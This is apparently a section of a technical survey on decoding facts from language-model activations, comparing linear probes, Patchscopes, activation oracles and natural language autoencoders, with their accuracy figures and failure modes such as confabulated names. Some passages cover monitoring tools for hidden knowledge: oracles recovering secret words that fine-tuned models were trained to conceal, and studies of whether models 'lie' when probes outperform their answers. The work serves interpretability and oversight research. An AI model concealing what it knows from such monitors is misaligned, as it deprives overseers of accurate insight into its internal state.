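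Propositional probes are nonlinear without being arbitrarily powerful. They multiply two activations, as attention heads do when they compare token positions, so a later layer could make the same comparison. Swapping the binding dimensions also changes the model's answers, which is direct evidence that the model uses the links these probes read. High accuracy from a large nonlinear probe would not provide that evidence.

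## Open-ended facts and decoders that answer in words

A more powerful probe can extract combinations of features that a linear probe can't, but no classifier can return an answer that isn't on its list of possible answers. A researcher can easily make a complete list of sports or musical instruments, but when the answer is a chief executive, spouse or record label, the right answer to a new question is usually missing from the list.

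### Forty companies, forty chief executives

Suppose we have activations for 40 companies, each run by a different CEO, and want a classifier that returns the CEO's name. In three-fold cross-validation, we split the companies into three groups, train on two and test on the third, and repeat until each group has been the test set. Each time, the classifier trains on about 27 companies, so it has about 27 rows of weights, one per CEO. It can only return the names of those CEOs, and none of them runs a company in the test set. Accuracy is therefore zero, even if every activation contains the CEO's name in a perfectly linear form, while picking one of the 40 names at random would average 2.5%.

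Adding rows for the missing names doesn't solve the problem. For each training example, logistic regression changes the row for name j by an amount proportional to

(y − p) h

where h is the activation, p is the probability the classifier currently gives to j, and y is 1 if j is the right answer and 0 otherwise. For a name that is never right in training, y is always 0, so each update lowers that name's score on the example at hand. If the extra rows also start out equal, they get identical updates and stay equal, so the classifier can't tell the missing names apart.

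Adding more companies doesn't help either, as long as each has its own CEO, because accuracy can't exceed the share of test questions whose answers also occur in the training set. If 20 people each ran two of the 40 companies, this limit would be about 68% with random three-fold splits. With 40 athletes and five sports, it would be close to 100%. A classifier may therefore score low on an open-ended relation regardless of what the activations encode.

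### Names, alternatives and descriptions

Many answers are longer than one token. A classifier can treat "Satya Nadella" as a single label, but only if that name is on its list of labels. An LRE needs no list of names, but it returns only one token, which may be just the start of a name. Barez and colleagues give the example of "photoperiodism". If a readout shows only "photo", the reader can't tell which word the model represents. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) describes a readout for whole phrases, but it still requires a list of candidates, because it computes a direction for each candidate phrase and compares it with the activation.

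A language model can write names that nobody listed in advance because it generates them one token at a time. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion three-token sequences, but the model computes only 50,000 scores at each step.

Some questions have several right answers. Google has two founders, for example, so a softmax classifier has to divide its probability between them. Scoring each label separately as yes or no would fix this, but the labels would still have to include both names. Other questions, such as who Miles Davis was, have no natural list of answers. "A jazz trumpeter from Illinois" and "the bandleader who recorded *Kind of Blue*" are both correct. A decoder could write either, but a person or another model, which can also make mistakes, then has to judge whether the text is correct.

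### Inserting an activation into a new prompt

Patchscopes, the simplest of the decoders discussed here, needs no training. Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, read facts from GPT-J as follows:

1. They ran the model on a text that mentions the subject, such as the United States, and saved the activation at the last token of the name ("States") from one layer, the source layer.
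2. They ran the model on a new prompt, "The largest city in x", where x is a placeholder.
3. At some target layer, they replaced the activation at x with the saved one.
4. They let the model finish the computation and continue the text for up to 20 tokens. If the continuation included "New York City", the reading counted as correct.

The new prompt contains the relation but not the subject, so information about the subject can only come from the inserted vector, though the layers above the insertion can still add knowledge. Researchers can query a different fact by changing "largest city" to "currency", without any new training, whereas an LRE would need a new matrix.

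The same technique can produce descriptions. Ghandeharioun and colleagues gave Vicuna, a model with 13 billion parameters, a prompt that listed three names with short descriptions and ended in x. They inserted activations from the end of "Diana, Princess of Wales". With activations from the first two layers, Vicuna described a country in the United Kingdom. With layer 4 it described a royal title, and with layer 6 it identified Diana herself. Few researchers would have included all of these descriptions in a probe's list of labels.

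The method can also go wrong in ways that have little to do with the activation. For Paris Hilton, Vicuna's descriptions went from rigatoni to Hilton hotels to the socialite, but from layer 7 onwards Vicuna often described x as a placeholder or a variable. This experiment used the same layer as source and target, so a late insertion left the original activations of x in all the layers below, where later tokens could still attend to them. More generally, Barez and colleagues point out that nobody trained the model to process inserted activations, so it may distort or lose what they contain.

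### The comparison with a probe on GPT-J

Ghandeharioun and colleagues compared this method directly with a logistic regression classifier, using relations from the dataset that Hernandez and colleagues had compiled for their LREs. Both methods started from the activation at the subject's last token. These are the average accuracies across source layers, in per cent:

| Task | Probe | Patchscope |
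|---|---|---|
| Fruit, inside colour | 37.4 | 38.0 |
| Fruit, outside colour | 35.5 | 71.0 |
| Object, category | 65.6 | 54.8 |
| Substance, phase | 73.8 | 91.9 |
| Tool, task | 10.1 | 48.1 |
| Company, CEO | 5.0 | 47.8 |
| Country, currency | 17.7 | 51.0 |
| Food, country of origin | 5.1 | 63.8 |
| Athlete, position | 75.9 | 72.2 |
| Athlete, sport | 53.8 | 46.3 |
| Product, company | 58.9 | 63.2 |
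| Star, constellation | 17.5 | 18.4 |

The Patchscope was significantly more accurate than the probe on six tasks. The probe was significantly more accurate on one, identifying the category of an object, and accuracy did not differ significantly on the other five.

The probe could only return answers from its training folds, the same problem as in the example with 40 companies. Few CEOs in the dataset head more than one company, so the probe could hardly have scored much above 5%. The appendix reports seven more tasks on which the probe scored zero at every layer. On one of them, capital cities, the Patchscope reached 61.6%. Ghandeharioun and colleagues left these tasks out of the main comparison because each had too few examples. The omission made the headline count more favourable to the probe.

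Even where answers repeated, the probe had few training examples. Half of the 12 tasks had fewer than 40 examples in total, which left at most 26 for training a classifier with 4,096 weights per label.

The scoring also gave the Patchscope many more chances to be right. A probe's top answer had to be correct, but a Patchscope reading counted as correct if any target layer produced the answer anywhere in 20 tokens. GPT-J has 28 layers. If each layer gave the right answer 5% of the time and their errors were independent, at least one would be right 76% of the time. The real attempts all start from the same activation, so their errors are far from independent and the advantage is smaller. But someone who didn't already know the answer would have 28 continuations and no way to tell which was right.

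The choice of facts also favoured the Patchscope, because Ghandeharioun and colleagues kept only those that GPT-J completed correctly within 20 tokens when given an ordinary prompt. Their significance tests treated the layers as independent measurements, although all layers processed the same examples, so the very small p-values overstate the certainty. Averaging over all source layers, however, hurt the Patchscope, which did best in early layers and fell behind the probe almost only in late ones.

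LREs help separate the effect of a closed list from the limits of linear readouts, because they are linear but don't need a list. Here are all three methods on GPT-J, in per cent:

| Relation | Classifier probe | Patchscope | LRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country, largest city | 0 | 67.8 | 92 |
| Country, capital | 0 | 61.6 | 88 |
| Athlete, sport | 53.8 | 46.3 | 76 |
| Star, constellation | 17.5 | 18.4 | 41 |
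| Company, CEO | 5.0 | 47.8 | 6 |
| Person, father | 0 | 25.3 | 7 |

The LRE column isn't strictly comparable with the others, since it doesn't average over source layers and only requires the first token to match, but the differences are large enough to be informative. For capitals and largest cities, the classifier's score of zero must come from its labels, because another linear readout recovers most of the answers. For CEOs and fathers, the LRE also does badly, while the Patchscope gets a substantial share right.

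The comparison therefore supports the claim that classifiers are unsuitable for open-ended relations. It also suggests that GPT-J's own layers can recover a company's CEO from its activation in cases where the linear methods tried so far cannot. But the LRE scored higher than the Patchscope on four of these six relations, so the comparison doesn't show that decoders are better than linear readouts in general.

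### Training a model to read activations

If a model handles inserted activations badly because they were absent from its training, the obvious remedy is to train it on them. Alexander Pan, Lijie Chen and Jacob Steinhardt did this in 2024 with LatentQA. Each training example consists of an activation, a question about it and the correct answer. In one example that Barez and colleagues describe, the activation comes from an instruction to reply with a brief sense of triumphant hubris. The question is how the assistant crafts its responses, and the answer mentions self-assured victory. Another language model wrote both the instructions and the question–answer pairs, so the training set can be large and the answers can take any form.

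*Activation Oracles* extends this recipe with more varied training. Karvonen and colleagues used about a million examples of three kinds:

- questions about a model's instructions, taken from LatentQA
- yes-or-no questions based on seven text classification datasets, such as whether a review is positive
- prediction of up to 20 tokens that came before or after the inserted activations in ordinary text

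The last kind needs no labels, so any text can supply more of it. Training the oracle for an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model took only ten hours on one H100 GPU.

The oracle's prompt gives the layer number, one placeholder per activation and a question. After the oracle's second layer, the method changes the oracle's own activation r at each placeholder to

r′ = r + ‖r‖ × h/‖h‖

where h is the activation to be read and ‖·‖ is a vector's length. If r is (3, 4), its length is 5, and inserting (0, 10) gives (3, 9). Inserting (0, 2) gives the same result, so the oracle receives only the direction of h, whereas a linear probe normally uses its length too. The rescaling keeps the sum within the range of values the oracle is used to. Karvonen and colleagues add the vector instead of replacing r because replacement made activations grow by about five orders of magnitude during training, according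 to Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*.

### What activation oracles recover

*Activation Oracles* tested its oracle on 20 copies of Gemma-2-9B, each fine-tuned to give hints about one secret word, such as "gold" or "moon", without saying it. The prompt doesn't contain the word either. The oracle named it 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best existing interpretability method. That method decoded activations with the model's output matrix, so the result doesn't compare the oracle with a trained linear probe. A classifier would have the same problem as with the CEOs. Each word belongs to only one model, so a classifier trained on 15 of the models couldn't name the secret words of the other five.

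A second test used facts closer to ordinary relational ones. Karvonen and colleagues invented 100 people with six attributes each, including a favourite food, a favourite board game and a country of origin, and fine-tuned models on 500 short texts about each person. They then gave a fine-tuned model only a sentence such as "My name is Maria Silva" and passed the activations to an oracle with a question such as what her favourite food was. The oracle had never been trained on activations from a fine-tuned model. In the open-weight models, accuracy was about 5% for an untrained decoder and about 14% for the full oracle. In Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5, it reached 35%.

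These figures are low compared with ordinary generation, where the fine-tuned models correctly answered over 80% of open-ended questions about the invented people. Some of the gap may be due to how the models stored the facts, since the same models were close to chance on yes-or-no versions of the questions.

Probes couldn't be trained on the same data because most answers applied to only three to five people. In earlier work, linear probes reached 25% on a related dataset whose answers repeated often enough for training. Because the datasets differ, the gap between 25% and 14% doesn't show that probes are better than oracles, but it doesn't support oracles either.

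#### Better answers and better questions

Oracles are also more accurate when they select an answer than when they produce one. Torrielli and colleagues tested four oracles on secret words and found that their written answers were right 17% to 65% of the time. When the oracles instead scored the 20 possible words, accuracy rose for all four and more than doubled for one. They explain that in free text, generic words such as "secret" take probability away from the correct word. Some failures therefore occur when the oracle writes its answer, after it has already extracted useful information.

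The choice of layer matters at least as much. With a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, accuracy was 41% for activations from three quarters of the way through the layers, but only 6% for those from the middle. A researcher who tried only the middle layer could easily have concluded that the model didn't represent the word.

Asking an oracle how confident it is doesn't help to identify its errors. For a model hiding the word "blue", the Qwen oracle reported 100% confidence in both a correct and an incorrect answer. Agreement between repeated answers works much better. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, sampled ten answers to each question about a secret word and kept only the questions on which at least eight agreed. This left 19.4% of the questions and raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3%. The filter also discarded about 60% of the correct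 answers, since the oracle was correct on 46.6% of all questions before filtering and only 18.3% (0.194 × 0.943) were both correct and kept.

Bauer and colleagues improved the oracles in other ways, mainly by replacing the LatentQA questions. They suspect that many of those questions were about details the activations don't contain, which would teach an oracle to guess. Their new questions are about what a model will write next in its reasoning. The resulting oracle was less vague and gave better answers overall, but it still often invented details.

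On questions with fixed answers, however, Bauer and colleagues' oracles consistently failed to beat simple linear probes after additional training on a set of narrow tasks about model reasoning. They also found that judging oracles by their yes-or-no answers can be misleading. On one task, an oracle that nearly always answered "No" had an accuracy of 50%, but the difference between its scores for "Yes" and "No" gave an AUC of 0.83.

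An oracle also doesn't always work from the same input as a probe. When Bauer and colleagues asked the original oracle why a model was about to reconsider its reasoning, the oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 with only the last activation and 2.10 with the last 50. Comparing an oracle given 50 activations with a probe given one would partly measure the difference in input.

#### Facts stated in a text

A decoder can also recover facts that the model has just read. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, tested several decoders on short texts of up to 64 tokens, giving each decoder only the activation at the last token. They asked one question about the gist of each text and one about a detail. For Llama-3.1-8B, a judge model gave these average scores on a scale from 0 to 1:

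| Decoder | Gist | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Patchscopes | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Activation oracle | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| LatentQA | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| AVPO | 0.59 | 0.62 |

Zhao and colleagues' method, AVPO, first reconstructs the text from the activation. A separate model then answers the question using only the reconstruction, so a reader can check what the decoder recovered before any question influenced it. The comparison is somewhat biased toward AVPO, because the model that judged the answers also supplied its training rewards. AVPO's reconstructions also became repetitive, and 28% consisted largely of repeated phrases.

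The near-zero scores for Patchscopes show how much training matters for this task. They don't contradict the earlier results on GPT-J, where the activation came from the end of a name and the prompt asked for one well-known attribute. The decoder's architecture also matters. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) reports that using a different model as the decoder hurts the recovery of exact facts more than it hurts classification or summaries, perhaps because small errors in translating activations between the models can change a name.

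### Natural language autoencoders

An oracle can only answer the questions that someone thinks to ask, and its training requires activations whose content is already known. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) avoids both requirements. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a language model together. The verbalizer receives an activation h and writes a description z of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to recover the activation. The training loss is the average squared distance between the original and the reconstruction:

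L = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

where R(z) is the reconstructor's output. A good description, by this measure, is one from which the reconstructor can recover the activation.

The reconstructor can learn by ordinary regression, adjusting its weights to bring R(z) closer to h. The verbalizer needs reinforcement learning because its output is a sequence of discrete words. For the open models, the method samples several descriptions of the same activation and makes those with the lowest reconstruction error more likely.

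The loss does not require the description to be readable, and in some early runs the descriptions became garbled. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first train both copies on summaries written by another model, then penalise the verbalizer for drifting too far from this starting point.

They measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / (average squared distance of h from the mean activation)

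If always guessing the mean gives an error of 0.5 and the NLA's error is 0.15, the FVE is 0.7. NLAs reach an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4 after the initial training on summaries, and 0.6 to 0.8 once training is finished. These scores don't mean that the descriptions contain 60% to 80% of the facts in an activation, because a topic or writing style may account for much of the variance and a particular person's name for very little.

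The descriptions do capture some information that affects the model's output. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line was about a man grabbing a carrot. At the end of that line, before the model had written anything, the NLA's description mentioned "rabbit" as a likely rhyme. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the description, changing the rabbit and related words to fit a mouse, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference between the two results to the model's activation. This worked only about half the time, making the model abandon "rabbit", often for "mouse" or "house".

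Producing such descriptions takes a lot of compute. Reinforcement learning for a 27-billion-parameter model took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors, and each reading requires generating hundreds of tokens. A scalar probe needs only one weighted sum per reading, so it can monitor every token of a long conversation with almost no extra compute.

### Right topic, wrong name

The NLA's description of the carrot couplet also included a false claim that the text contained the phrase "Wearing my white jacket". Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, uses this example to warn that descriptions can include invented details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's theme were more reliable than claims about specifics. For a passage on Korean historical records, for example, an NLA correctly identified the subject but named a source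 that the passage didn't mention. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true.

They advise reading descriptions for themes and trusting repeated claims more than isolated ones. This is sensible for investigating a model's general state, but less helpful for reading relational facts, because the answer is usually a specific detail.

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, measured the problem in the four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. A judge model split each description into separate claims and checked them against the source text. Between 76% and 93% of the claims were unsupported or contradicted. Some of these may be reasonable predictions about what comes next, which the initial summaries encouraged and the source text could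 not confirm, but many are plain errors. In one source text, Jonn Hart was a stage name and the man's real name was Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description recovered the relation, correctly saying that the passage was about someone's real name, but got the object wrong, offering Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell.

Another model, given only the same descriptions, could still answer multiple-choice questions about properties of the source text with 79% to 86% accuracy and pick the text's true continuation from ten options at least 96% of the time. Choosing among given options requires much less precision than producing a name.

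A small calculation shows how training for reconstruction can reward false names. Suppose a text mentions one of ten kings, all equally likely. The activation for each king has length 1, with 0.8 along a direction that all ten share and 0.6 along a direction of his own. Lek and colleagues show that the lowest possible average loss for a given description is

2 − 2‖μ‖

where μ is the average of all the activations that receive this description. If the verbalizer always writes "a Korean king", μ has 0.8 along the shared direction and 0.06 along each of the ten others. Its length is 0.822, so the loss is 0.36. Now suppose the verbalizer names a king and is right 40% of the time, with its errors spread evenly over the other nine. Then μ has 0.8 along the shared direction, 0.24 along the named king's and 0.04 along each of the others. Its length is 0.844, and the loss falls to 0.31. Naming a king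 improves the reconstruction even though 60% of the names are wrong, because the reconstructor can learn how far to trust them. A human reader sees only a confident name.

Whether training makes confabulation worse is still unclear. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat in their Claude models, and they take this as a sign that reinforcement learning probably doesn't encourage invention directly. They also found that deleting true claims harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones. When Lek and colleagues trained NLAs for three open models with the same recipe, false claims and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved. The two studies used different models and different judges, and either difference could explain the disagreement. Lek and colleagues propose an alternative, Flow-NLA, which rewards descriptions for narrowing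 down the whole range of possible activations instead of only their average. It slowed the growth of false claims but didn't eliminate them.

False names can also make a decoder look more accurate than it is. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applies NLAs to the differences between a fine-tuned model's activations and those of the original, and counts how often the descriptions mention the fine-tuned model's secret word. For one Qwen model, 40% of the descriptions mentioned "book" when the secret was a different word. A high hit rate for "book" would therefore be weak evidence that the decoder had detected the secret, although false mentions of most other words were rare.

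Two decoders can also describe the same activation quite differently. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compares an NLA's description with an oracle's answer to a single general request. The two texts shared only a minority of their concepts, and readers of the oracle's answer were somewhat worse than readers of the NLA's description at identifying the true account of what the model was processing.

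## Whether a reading comes from the activations or from elsewhere

Suppose we give a decoder the activation at the end of "Microsoft", ask who runs the company, and get the answer "Satya Nadella". The activation may contain the chief executive's name, or it may only identify the company, in which case the decoder supplies the name from its own weights. The decoder can do this because it is a language model trained on many texts about Microsoft. The answer is correct either way, so we can't infer from its accuracy alone what the activation contained or what facts the target (the model that produced the activation) encodes.

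Probes have a similar problem. Suppose the activations for a set of athletes encode nationality but not sport. A probe trained on labelled athletes can learn from the labels that the Canadians mostly play ice hockey and the Brazilians mostly football, and then predict the sport of new athletes fairly well. A probe can also pick up on surface features of a text, such as the length of an answer, if they correlate with the right label.

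### Control tasks for probes

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by memorising. They used part-of-speech tagging, which labels each word in a text as a noun, a verb and so on, with activations from an early language model called ELMo. Their control task gives every word in the vocabulary a random label and keeps that label wherever the word occurs. ELMo can't have learned these labels, so a probe has to recognise each word and memorise its label. They define

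selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Suppose a probe predicts which of five sports an athlete plays, and 80 of the 100 test sentences are about athletes who also appear in the training data. For the control task, we assign each athlete a random sport. A probe that memorises the sport assigned to each training athlete gets those 80 sentences right and guesses about four of the other 20 correctly, so its control accuracy is about 84%.

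| Probe | Real sports | Random sports | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear | 88% | 84% | 4 points |
| Linear | 86% | 40% | 46 points |

The nonlinear probe is slightly more accurate, but memorising could account for almost all of its accuracy. The linear probe memorises much less, so its 86% accuracy is better evidence about the activations.

Hewitt and Liang found a similar contrast. A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on real tags and 71.2% on random ones. The difference, called selectivity, was 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5 points. Which layer of ELMo looked better also depended on the measure. Linear probes were 0.6 points more accurate on the first layer than on the second, but 5.4 points more selective on the second, perhaps because the first layer makes individual words easier to recognise.

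*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that such control tasks don't resemble natural language. For example, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it has the same label everywhere, so the best strategy is to memorise each word's label. Low selectivity therefore shows that a probe could have memorised its answers, but not that it did so on the real task.

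For facts about named things, such as which sport an athlete plays, researchers can prevent this kind of memorisation by putting each athlete in either the training data or the test data, but not both. But a probe can still use nationality to guess a new athlete's sport. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a control that could account for this shortcut. Its probes predict whether transplanting an activation from a model's written reasoning will recover the right answer. Activations from earlier in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well merely by detecting position. The control shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, which leaves position as the only useful signal. On average, the real probes had an AUC 0.28 higher than these controls in a Llama model and 0.26 higher in a Qwen model. For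 athletes, researchers could shuffle the sports among people of the same nationality.

### Answering from the text alone

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested whether decoders need activations at all. They call information privileged if someone can get it by inspecting a model's internal states but not by prompting the model. Their first test used six relations from the earlier comparison of Patchscopes and probes on GPT-J, including a country's currency and an athlete's sport. As a baseline, they gave an ordinary copy of the model the original text and the question, with no activations. These are the average accuracies, in per cent:

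| What the decoder receives | Llama-3.1-8B | Ministral-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Activations for the whole text, after LatentQA training | 64 | 61 |
| One activation (Patchscopes) | 38 | 27 |
| The text itself | 64 | 68 |

A model could therefore do as well on this benchmark by reading the text as by reading activations. The decoders may still have used the target's knowledge. Target and decoder started from the same weights, so even a decoder that read the target perfectly would have had little room to beat the baseline, and the benchmark can't distinguish reading the target's knowledge from recalling the decoder's own. The same doubt applies to the 48% of company CEOs that Patchscopes recovered from GPT-J. GPT-J was also the decoder, so the activation may have identified only the company, while the decoder's layers supplied the name.

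Li and colleagues then showed that subjects can be identified from activations well enough for this. They trained a separate model to reconstruct a text from its activations and gave only the reconstruction to an ordinary Llama model. Average accuracy was again 64% with activations for the whole text. It was about 30% with a single activation, compared with 38% for Patchscopes, which had the advantage of an attempt at every target layer.

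One way to try to separate a decoder's knowledge from that of the model it reads is to use a decoder from another model family. If the new decoder fails, though, that is only weak evidence about where the original decoder got its answers. Li and colleagues trained Ministral to read Llama's activations, and its average accuracy was 8%, compared with 61% for a Llama decoder at the same layer. Ministral could answer 68% of the questions from the text, so it didn't fail for lack of knowledge. Most likely it couldn't work out which country or athlete an activation represented.

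### Facts that only the target has learned

A cleaner test uses facts that the decoder couldn't have learned in its own training. Li and colleagues fine-tuned targets on biographies of made-up people, with attributes such as a country of origin and a favourite food. When the attributes fitted the stereotypes suggested by the people's names, a LatentQA decoder gave the right country 72% of the time. When they shuffled the attributes among the people, its accuracy fell to 3%. The decoders' answers matched the original stereotypes better than the facts the target had learned, so the answers came largely from the names.

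In a third version, both the people and their attributes were fantasy inventions, and every decoder scored zero. This test was especially hard because the decoders had to produce the invented attributes as answers.

Li and colleagues next taught the fantasy facts to the decoder. They used 200 people and at most ten possible answers per attribute, and compared a target that had learned the facts with one that hadn't. These are averages over the six attributes, in per cent:

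| Decoder, taught the facts | Target also taught | Target not taught |
|---|---|---|
| Patchscopes | 35 | 37 |
| LatentQA decoder | 24 | 27 |

Li and colleagues are too strict in arguing that a faithful decoder would have scored zero on the untaught target, because guessing among ten answers is right 10% of the time, and Patchscopes gets many guesses. But if the decoders had been reading the target's knowledge, they should have been more accurate on the taught target than on the untaught one, and they weren't. A linear probe on the taught target averaged 25%. Li and colleagues consider it more likely that the probe's answers came from the activations, but their comparison with the untaught target doesn't include the probe.

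Other decoders have passed tests of this kind. The secret words from *Activation Oracles* were in the target model's weights but not in the prompt. Torrielli and colleagues point out that an oracle without activations would receive the same input for all 20 words, so it could be right at most 5% of the time. All four of their oracles scored well above that. The oracles that Karvonen and colleagues tested on invented people also recovered some facts they had never learned. Those oracles had more varied training than the LatentQA decoders, which may explain why they did better.

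#### Same words, different state

Even a decoder that relies on the activations may recover only the text behind them, a problem known as text inversion. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* and a longer LessWrong post on the same work, *current activation oracles are hard to use*, describe tests in which the nearby text doesn't reveal the answer. In one, a model worked on problems that were either complete or missing a key number. The researchers selected 54 phrases that could occur in either case, such as "That means we only need to", and gave the oracle only the activations for those phrases. For 53 of the 54 phrases, the oracle gave the same classification whether or not the problem was complete, and it never identified the missing information.

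The experimenters also asked the oracle about topics that Chinese models censor, such as the Tiananmen Square protests. Its answers sometimes revealed more without activations than with them. The oracle was a fine-tuned copy of Qwen, so its weights already contained the facts, and the fine-tuning seems to have weakened its censorship.

The oracle did detect one internal change that the text didn't reveal, a "pirate" vector that the experimenters added to a model's activations. The vector was too weak to alter the model's writing noticeably, and a language model that read the output found no difference. Oracles can therefore detect information in activations that isn't apparent in the text, although the signal here was artificial and not a stored fact.

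### When probes and answers disagree

Researchers have long noticed that probes sometimes judge statements more accurately than the model itself does when asked, and some took this as a sign that models lie. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, looked for other explanations in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. These are their accuracies for GPT-J, in per cent:

| Test | Model's answer | Linear probe | Combination |
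|---|---|---|---|
| General yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) | 61.8 | 62.5 | 62.7 |
| Science questions (SciQ) | 84.1 | 88.6 | 90.5 |
| True and false claims (CREAK) | 50.4 | 71.0 | 71.3 |

CREAK was the only dataset on which the probe was often confidently right when the model was confidently wrong. On the others, most disagreements arose because either the probe or the model was unsure, and much of the probe's advantage came from better calibration. A weighted average of their probabilities beat both on the science questions, so the model's answers must reflect some information that the linear probe missed.

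The probes also had the advantage of training on many labelled examples, while the model answered without any. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on correct question–answer pairs, its answers became 6.9 points more accurate than the probe's on SciQ and 4.0 points more accurate on CREAK, but were still 1.7 points less accurate on BoolQ. If only the probe gets labels, its higher accuracy may therefore come from training rather than from access to hidden knowledge.

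GPT-J scored 50.4% on CREAK, which is about chance. Liu and colleagues used only one prompt per test and suspected that a better prompt would change the result. Later work on a different task shows how a model can rank statements well and still answer at chance.

### A model that always answers YES

In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli asked models whether a conclusion followed from a list of premises. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid and half were invalid, with each invalid one made by a single change in meaning, such as adding "not". The smallest model, Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters, answered YES every time, so its accuracy was 50%. A linear probe on its activations had an AUC of 0.96 and an accuracy of 90%, although each test used a logical structure absent from the probe's training data.

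This looks like a clear case of hidden knowledge, but most of it was visible in the model's own output scores. The logit margin is

m = score for YES − score for NO

and the model answers YES whenever m is positive. The margin had an AUC of 0.89, so valid conclusions usually had higher margins than invalid ones. But every margin was positive, and their average was 4.6 standard deviations above zero.

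The fix is to subtract a constant from each margin. Suppose a valid conclusion has a margin of 3.6 and an invalid one has a margin of 2.1, and both get a YES. Subtracting 2.93, the average cutoff that Villuri and colleagues fitted, changes the margins to 0.67 and −0.83, so the valid conclusion still gets a YES and the invalid one gets a NO. This correction, fitted on 29 logical structures and tested on the thirtieth, raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Using the median margin as the cutoff worked equally well and required no labels, only the knowledge that half of the conclusions were valid.

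Adding four worked examples to the prompt had much the same effect. It moved the average margin almost exactly to zero, left the ranking mostly unchanged and raised accuracy to 82%. Across 90 combinations of model, wording and answer labels, accuracy fell steadily as the average margin moved away from zero (rank correlation −0.93).

Larger Qwen models had much less need of either a probe or a correction:

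| | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, choosing YES or NO | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| AUC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Accuracy with a fitted cutoff | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |

When the 8B model could write freely, its accuracy was only 84.8%, because 113 of its responses contained neither YES nor NO. The lack of a YES or NO is also little evidence about what the model had worked out.

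#### Miscalibrated, concealed or absent

Villuri and colleagues distinguish three reasons why a model's answers might be no better than chance:

| Regime | Margin | Probe | What could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | ranks well | ranks well | a different cutoff |
| Concealed | near chance | ranks well | access to activations |
| Absent | near chance | near chance | nothing that a linear probe can provide |

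The 0.6B model was mostly miscalibrated, and a smaller concealed part accounts for the difference between 0.89 and 0.96. "Absent" is too strong a name for the last regime, since a fact can be present in a form that no linear probe can read. The scheme also omits a case from the same paper. When the prompt asked for "B" if a conclusion followed and "A" otherwise, the 4B model's margin had an AUC of 0.03 with one ordering of the options. The margin ranked the conclusions almost perfectly backwards, which no change of cutoff can fix.

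One test of the absent regime used a task in which an ant moves around a grid and the model has to judge whether a given final position is correct. Every wrong position was the right answer to another problem, so the position alone couldn't reveal that it was wrong. On long paths, the 0.6B model's margin had an AUC of 0.54 and the probe had 0.58, both close to chance. On short paths, which the model could partly follow, the margin had an AUC of 0.59 and the probe had 0.70.

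#### What the probe could learn without the premises

The probe's AUC of 0.96 on the logic task overstates how much reasoning it detected. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises, a probe still had an AUC of 0.82, apparently because many of the altered conclusions sounded implausible. Without premises, the AUC was 0.93 for conclusions altered by adding a negation, but only 0.59 for those that swapped the roles of two things and so kept the same words. With premises, the AUC for these swaps was 0.92, which is the best evidence that the model had compared the conclusion with its premises.

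Surface features were an even bigger problem when the models had to write their own conclusions. In the 4B model, ten simple features of the visible answer, including its length and whether it was complete, predicted correctness with an AUC of 0.95, while probes on the activations reached only 0.82. Wrong answers were often fragments, so the text alone was usually enough to spot them. Labelling answers as correct based on shared keywords made the problem worse, because the labels themselves partly reflected surface features.

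### From logic to factual recall

Villuri and colleagues suggest that most of what other researchers call hidden knowledge is this kind of miscalibration. Their evidence supports this claim for yes-or-no questions about logic, where the prompt contains all the information needed to answer. Factual recall differs in ways that limit how far the evidence applies to it.

*Inside-Out* compared rankings, which don't depend on a cutoff, so a badly placed cutoff can't explain the gap it found. Its probe also ranked answers better than P(True), the output score most like a logit margin. On the logic task, by contrast, the 8B model's logit margin had an AUC within 0.01 of the probe's. Among models of similar size, the gap between probe and output may therefore be larger for facts than for logic. However, the *Inside-Out* probe was trained on labelled questions and P(True) wasn't, so some of the probe's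 lead may come from the benefit of training that Liu and colleagues identified.

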